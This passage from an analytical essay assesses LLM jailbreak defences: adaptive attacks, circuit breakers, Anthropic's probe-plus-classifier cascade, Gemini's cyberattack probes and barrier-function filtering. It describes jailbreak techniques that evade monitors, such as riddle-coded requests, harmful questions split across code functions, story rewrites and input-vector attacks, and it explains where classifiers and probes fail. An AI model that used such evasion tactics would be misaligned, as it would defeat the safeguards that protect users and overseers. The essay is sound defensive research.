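An adaptive test gives better evidence than a static one, but it can still be too easy. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences for machine learning models that researchers had published at leading conferences. The developers had already tried to test these defences adaptively, but Tramèr and colleagues got around all thirteen. No single strategy would have worked on every defence, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that researchers have to tune each attack carefully by hand.

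BarrierSteer's adaptive test falls short of this standard. The attack optimises its prompts against the steered model, but it is a general method that predates BarrierSteer, and an attack designed around barrier functions might do better. The 1.6% success rate on Llama 2 is therefore evidence about one attack run with limited effort, and the best possible attack could succeed much more often.

No number of failed attacks can prove a worst-case guarantee, because a single untried prompt could still disprove it. Tran and colleagues claim no such guarantee for the text, and they list stronger adaptive attacks among the tests still to be done.

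Static tests are still worth running. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a study of attacks that hide instructions in the material a model reads, describes them as a useful baseline that does not show what a resourceful attacker can do. Many people who want to jailbreak a chatbot will copy a prompt from the internet, and a defence that stops known prompts will stop most of these people. BarrierSteer's static results are encouraging as evidence that it can stop such attackers.

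The choice of training data may also limit robustness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that image classifiers trained against a fixed set of attacks failed quickly once attackers adapted. Training made classifiers meaningfully robust only when developers searched for new attacks on the current model throughout training, and only against the kinds of attack they searched for. The equivalent for BarrierSteer would be to repeatedly attack the steered model and retrain the barriers, which would take much more computation.

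### Circuit breakers from 2024 to 2025

Researchers have had longer to test circuit breakers, a defence that changes hidden states through training instead of correcting them during generation. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, start with a copy of the model and add small trainable adapters to it. Let h be a hidden state in the original model and h_new the state for the same text in the copy. The training losses are

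harmful text: max(0, cos(h, h_new))

harmless text: the distance between h and h_new

For example, if h = (3, 4), moving the new state to (4, −3), which is at right angles to h, reduces the loss for harmful text to zero. The aim is to remove the internal states the model needs to continue a harmful answer while keeping the states for harmless text nearly unchanged. Training starts with all the weight on the loss for harmful text and ends with equal weight on the losses for harmful and harmless text.

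Circuit breakers, like steering, assume that controlling the hidden states will control the text, although they don't run a classifier during generation or define a safe set that the states must stay inside. Zou and colleagues argue that the defence should work against unforeseen attacks because it targets the states behind harmful answers rather than any particular kind of prompt.

In Zou and colleagues' 2024 tests, Mistral 7B's average rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 76.7% to 9.8%, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. These averages cover direct requests and nine attacks. PAIR, an attack that uses another language model to refine its prompts, still succeeded 23.3% of the time on Mistral. The models' scores on general ability tests fell by less than 1%. Zou and colleagues checked the automated judge's labels by hand.

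Zou and colleagues also tried an attack that changes the input vectors directly and is not limited to vectors that correspond to real tokens. They call this an unrealistically strong threat, since an ordinary user can only send text, but included it to approximate the worst case. The attack succeeded 15.7% of the time on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama 3.

A month after those two figures were reported, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to the same type of attack and reached an ASR of 100%. They conclude that the original claims may overestimate the defence's robustness, but caution that the result might not carry over to the threats that matter for deployed language models.

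In 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported a 100% attack success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench, using an automated attack that adapts to the defence. This result is harder to dismiss as an artefact of giving the attacker unrealistic access. But the success rate doesn't measure how much work each success took, and a defence that makes attacks slow and expensive can still be useful.

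*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes the same pattern in other defences, which looked robust against fixed attacks but failed when attackers optimised against them. It presents its re-tests as harder tests, not as corrections of the original papers. That seems the fairest way to read the circuit-breaker results too. The 2024 figures can be accurate for the attacks that Zou and colleagues ran, but the later results contradict the broader hope that the defence would hold against unforeseen attacks.

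In Tran and colleagues' comparison, circuit breakers did much worse even against static attacks. The attack success rate fell from 19.5% to 9.9% on Gemma 2 9B and stayed at 23.9% on Qwen2 1.5B. This isn't a replication, because they retrained the defence on their own data and applied its loss at one layer instead of the original two. But the results suggest that the method's success depends heavily on its training setup.

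Zou and colleagues also tested ordinary probes on hidden states, using the same training data. If a probe flagged any token of the answer, the system stopped and gave a refusal instead. They set the threshold so that false alarms were about as common as with circuit breakers.

| Defence | Mistral 7B: average ASR | Llama 3 8B: average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
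| Small neural network probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 11.2% | 3.1% |

These averages cover direct requests and four attacks. The neural network probe came fairly close to the performance of circuit breakers without changing the model, and on Mistral it did slightly better against the attack on input vectors. However, optimising inputs or training a model against a hidden-state monitor can make the monitor miss harmful output. Zou and colleagues tested their probes only against attackers who didn't know about them.

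## Hidden-state classifiers in deployed systems, and checks on the text

Anthropic and Google have both described how they use probes to protect models that the public can use. The probe scores hidden states while the model runs, and a high score leads the system to block the exchange or send it to a text classifier. Neither company's account involves steering, so premise 3, that an edit changes the text as well as the score, doesn't apply. The system still depends on good labels, on the probe classifying new states correctly, and on attackers not finding the cases it gets wrong.

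### What a check on the text can miss

Anthropic began with text classifiers. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) had one classifier for the user's prompt and another that checked the answer as the model produced it. An output classifier like this avoids part of the latent–semantic gap because it evaluates the words the user receives, regardless of which layer or random draw produced them.

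But semantic safety also depends on context, and the output classifier received only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that exploited this. In its example, the user poses a riddle about making "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift", which stand for hydrochloric acid and its ingredients. The model answers in the same terms, so the answer reads like a fairy tale to anyone who hasn't seen the clues. Other attackers split a harmful question across several functions in a piece of code and had the model reassemble it, which got the question past the input classifier.

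Such disguises make the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other. The difference worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces the model's capability even less.

Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. The exchange classifier was harder to fool but cost about 50% more to run. To save money, Anthropic then had a small text classifier screen everything and send about 10% of the traffic to a larger one. The small classifier still accounted for about 77% of the total cost because it was a second language model reading every token, and a probe now does the screening instead.

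### How Anthropic's probe scores an exchange

The probe is a linear classifier that reads, for each token, the hidden states from all the model's layers joined into one long vector. It did worse in tests when it used fewer layers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe like this on Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate text classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many.

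A single token can get a high score by accident, so the training procedure averages the scores over 16 consecutive tokens. If 15 tokens score −5 and one scores 20, the average is about −3.4 and the exchange passes. Once deployed, the system keeps a running average that gives the most weight to recent tokens, which requires storing only one number.

The labels apply to whole exchanges, as they do in BarrierSteer, but the loss treats them differently. Let z_t be the smoothed score at token t. The weight of that token in the loss is

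w_t = e^(z_t)/(e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + …)

Suppose that three positions in a harmful exchange score −4, −3 and 3. The last one gets 99.7% of the weight, so scoring the opening as harmless adds very little to the probe's loss, which is about 0.06 in total. With equal weights the loss would be 2.4, and training would push up the scores of the harmless opening words. If the whole exchange is harmless, the same three scores give a loss of about 3.0, because nearly all the weight falls on the last position, where the high score is a false alarm.

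The probe then no longer estimates the risk that the rest of the answer will turn harmful, as it can with copied labels. Instead, it learns to flag harm only once there is evidence of it. That suits a system that can stop an answer at any token, although the user may already have read the beginning.

Anthropic used language models to generate the training exchanges, guided by a written list of what counts as harmful and harmless in chemistry, biology, radiology and nuclear science. The probe was trained on about a quarter of these exchanges, and more data did not improve it. Its training labels were probabilities from a text classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4. If that classifier consistently rates a harm as safe, the probe's training labels will probably mark it as safe too.

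On about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to jailbreak a model, the all-layer probe had an attack success rate of roughly 1.4%, almost as low as the rate for a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The true rate may be higher, because Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even near the end of the answer. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifier did. The cause could be the same reliance on wording that Wang and colleagues found, but Cunningham and colleagues don't say.

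### What the human tests found

In the complete system, the probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the text classifier. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the text classifier's. Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

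The table compares it with the earlier versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
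| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The screening model accounts for 77% of the 27.8% compute overhead, so removing it leaves 6.4%. Sending 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier instead of 10% reduces this to the reported 3.5%. The probe adds almost no compute.

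The evidence that the probe also made the system more robust is much weaker. If red-teamers had found vulnerabilities at the same rate as with the two text classifiers, they would have found 1.7 on average in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the rate for the original pair of classifiers, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. In the system's favour, the later red-teamers had sample questions and grading criteria, and the one successful attack took 30 hours to find. They spent about 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got detailed answers to all eight questions.

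Cunningham and colleagues compare their new system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system, but their own rebuilt version of that system refused only 0.073%. Both systems that used an exchange classifier without a probe refused slightly less than the new one. The 0.05% includes any refusals that were correct, so it is an upper limit on the share of all traffic that the system wrongly refused, not strictly a false-positive rate.

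These results are all the developer's own. Anthropic ran the bounty programme, and language models graded the answers. The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI also attacked versions of the system. The paper acknowledges their work but doesn't report what each found.

Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the system with two text classifiers, but experts outside the programme found one, using automated tools and considerable effort. Finding no universal jailbreak in the same kind of programme is therefore weak evidence that experts couldn't break the version with the probe.

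### Google's probes for cyberattack requests

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied a narrower task. Their probes check only the user's input, not the model's answer, for requests to help with cyberattacks. The probes use hidden states from one layer near the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues say the findings informed the probes Google has deployed, but the error rates below come from their research tests, not from Gemini's live traffic.

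Pooling, which combines the token scores into one score for the prompt, turned out to be the main difficulty. A user can paste 900,000 tokens of code into Gemini with a harmful request in it. Suppose that 20 tokens of the request score 10 and all the others score −1. The average over the prompt is −0.9998, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request. Taking the highest score solves this, but a long prompt offers many chances for a false peak. If each position had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false peak, a harmless prompt of this length would raise an alarm 59% of the time.

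The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It transforms each hidden state with a small neural network, computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest average. The table compares it with a linear probe that averages over the whole prompt, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given the prompt as text and asked to classify it.

| Test | Averaging linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
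|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: unrelated short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| False alarms: unrelated very long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Missed: short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed: attacks in very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed: attacks over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
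| Missed: known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Missed: automated red-teaming | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The selected probe was trained on no very long prompts and no jailbreaks, so its results on both are good evidence of generalisation. Its training data did include harmless questions that look like attacks, such as a request to explain how hackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach. Security experts labelled these questions. The training data for Wang's probes lacked this kind of contrast.

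In the automated red-teaming test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as a story, and the selected probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt. Attacks that build up over several turns also remain a weak point.

A false-alarm rate of 0.7% would be far too high for a system that blocks whatever it flags. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a million requests contain 100 attacks. The probe would flag about 91 of them along with 7,000 harmless requests, so only 1.3% of its flags would be correct.

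Kramár and colleagues give the probe two thresholds. The system uses the probe's classification when the score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and sends the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it sent about 8% of cases to Flash, its error was lower than that of the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. Another version did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every case.

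### When two checks miss the same answers

Combining a probe with a text classifier helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose that each misses 10% of harmful answers, and that either one can block an answer. If their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. If they miss the same answers, they still miss 10%. In general, the combined miss rate is

0.01 + 0.09ρ

where ρ is the correlation between one check missing an answer and the other missing it. A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, halfway between these two cases.

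If the text classifier sees only the answers that the probe escalates, the probe mainly saves money, and a harmful answer gets through when either check misses it. If each check independently misses 10% of harmful answers, the system misses 19%. Designers therefore set a low threshold for the probe, so that it escalates more answers. If the probe then misses only 1% of harmful answers, the system misses about 10.9%. The low threshold also causes more false alarms, but these matter little because the text classifier can clear them.

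Anthropic gets some extra protection by including the probe's score again in the final score. With a refusal threshold of zero, a probe score of 3 and a text classifier score of −2 give a weighted total of 0.75, so the system refuses. The text classifier alone would have allowed the answer.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and a text classifier ranked the jailbreak attempts less similarly, as measured by rank correlation, than two text classifiers did. Averaging the scores of the probe and the text classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than averaging the scores of two text classifiers. They chose the weights for the average using the test data, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but equal weights did nearly as well.

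This is encouraging, especially since the probe had learned from a text classifier's labels. But a rank correlation covers all the scores, while the safety of the combined system depends on the attacks that both checks miss. The Gemini results also leave that overlap unknown. The selected probe missed 42.46% of the automated red-teaming attacks and Flash missed 20.65%, so the share that both missed could be anything from zero to 20.65%.

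The errors may differ because a text classifier has to decode a disguised answer by itself, whereas a model that writes a useful answer in code probably has to represent what the code means. Kramár and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Youstra and colleagues in which probes defended against cipher attacks better than language models did. A text classifier could also have the advantage, because one built on a better-informed model might recognise a dangerous factual error that the guarded model makes with confidence.

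Low overlap on old jailbreaks is also no assurance of low overlap on new ones, which attackers can tailor to both checks.

### Barriers on a text classifier's score

A text classifier can also control generation. Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, applied a barrier function to text instead of hidden states, and they give a fuller account in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025). Let h(x) be a classifier's score for the text x so far, with positive scores for desirable text. (This h is a score, not a hidden state.) The system may add token t only if

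h(x followed by t) ≥ γh(x)

for some γ between 0 and 1. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they sum to one. Miyaoka and Inoue prove that this is the smallest possible change to the model's probabilities that satisfies the rule, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

Suppose the text scores 0.5 and γ = 0.8, so the next score must be at least 0.4. The model gives "good" a probability of 50%, "fine" 30% and "awful" 20%, and the resulting texts would score 0.6, 0.42 and −0.3. The filter removes "awful", which raises the probability of "good" to 62.5% and "fine" to 37.5%.

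If the text starts with a positive score and an allowed token is always available, the score never becomes negative. The filter tests the actual text that each token would produce, so this guarantee requires no assumption about how hidden states move, and in this respect it is stronger than BarrierSteer's. However, if the starting text scores −0.5, the next text needs to score only −0.4, so the text can improve at every step and still be undesirable.

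The classifier's score is as much a proxy for safety as a probe's score is. Miyaoka and Inoue used a sentiment classifier because they wanted to generate positive text, but a recipe for poison written in a cheerful tone might pass it at every token. They also note that the classifier was trained on complete texts and may be unreliable on a fragment such as "It is a". Judging fragments can also rule out sentences that start negatively but end positively, such as their example, "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" They suggest testing several tokens at a time to allow for such sentences.

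The filter also takes a lot of compute because it has to run the classifier on each candidate token. A 500-token answer with at least 30 candidates per step would need at least 15,000 classifier runs.

#### Perfect scores from a surrogate

*Neuro-Symbolic Generative Diffusion Models for Physically Grounded, Robust, and Safe Generation* describes the clearest example of the proxy problem, a method whose output always passes the method's own test. It uses a language model that refines a whole passage over several rounds instead of adding one token at a time. During these rounds, an optimiser adjusts the token probabilities until the decoded passage satisfies a constraint.

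The toxicity constraint limits the score from a surrogate, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. For prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the share of passages over the limit was as follows.

| Model | Limit 0.25 | Limit 0.50 | Limit 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.9% | 27.8% | 23.1% |
| Diffusion model without the constraint | 32.1% | 23.2% | 17.2% |
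| Diffusion model with the constraint | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The paper defines the constraint by the surrogate's score, so the zeros show that the optimiser can reliably satisfy the surrogate, but not how many passages people would call toxic. As with gradient-based steering, the optimiser may even push the text towards the classifier's mistakes. The text also became somewhat less natural, with median perplexity rising from 39.8 to between 43.2 and 45.4, depending on the limit.

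The same paper reports zero violations for molecules, where the rules are explicit. For example, a program can check whether a molecule contains an aldehyde group, and the method removes any it finds. This result does show that the forbidden structures are absent. But "non-toxic" in that experiment means only that a molecule passed five such filters, and a molecule can be poisonous for other reasons.

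### Checking again or changing the answer

A detector's mistakes can be easy to correct. Anthropic's probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, and the system refused only 0.05%, so about 99% of the escalated exchanges went ahead unchanged. If Anthropic had steered the model whenever the probe reached that threshold, it would have edited the answers in all of those exchanges. The edits might have been harmless, but each could have spoiled a good answer.

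A second check could also have helped SaP's classifier. Ministral 8B became nearly useless on MMLU when it refused every question the classifier flagged. A text classifier might have cleared most of those questions, though running it on such a large share of traffic would have taken a lot of compute.

Steering also weakens the evidence that the score provides. A controller edits a hidden state until its score improves, so a good score is partly a result of the editing, whereas a detector scores an answer that hasn't been altered to pass. Unless a separate classifier checks the steered answer, the system releases it unchecked.

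An advantage of steering is that the user may get a helpful, safe answer instead of a refusal. To get this benefit, a developer could use a probe to find suspicious states, steer from there, and run an independent text classifier on the conversation and the resulting response. The classifier would have to be kept out of choosing the edit, or its approval would be as little evidence of safety as the surrogate's zeros.

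Production systems may next feed classifier scores directly into the way the model samples words, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. This could reduce both harmful answers and refusals, but the developer would need another classifier or human readers to check whether it did.
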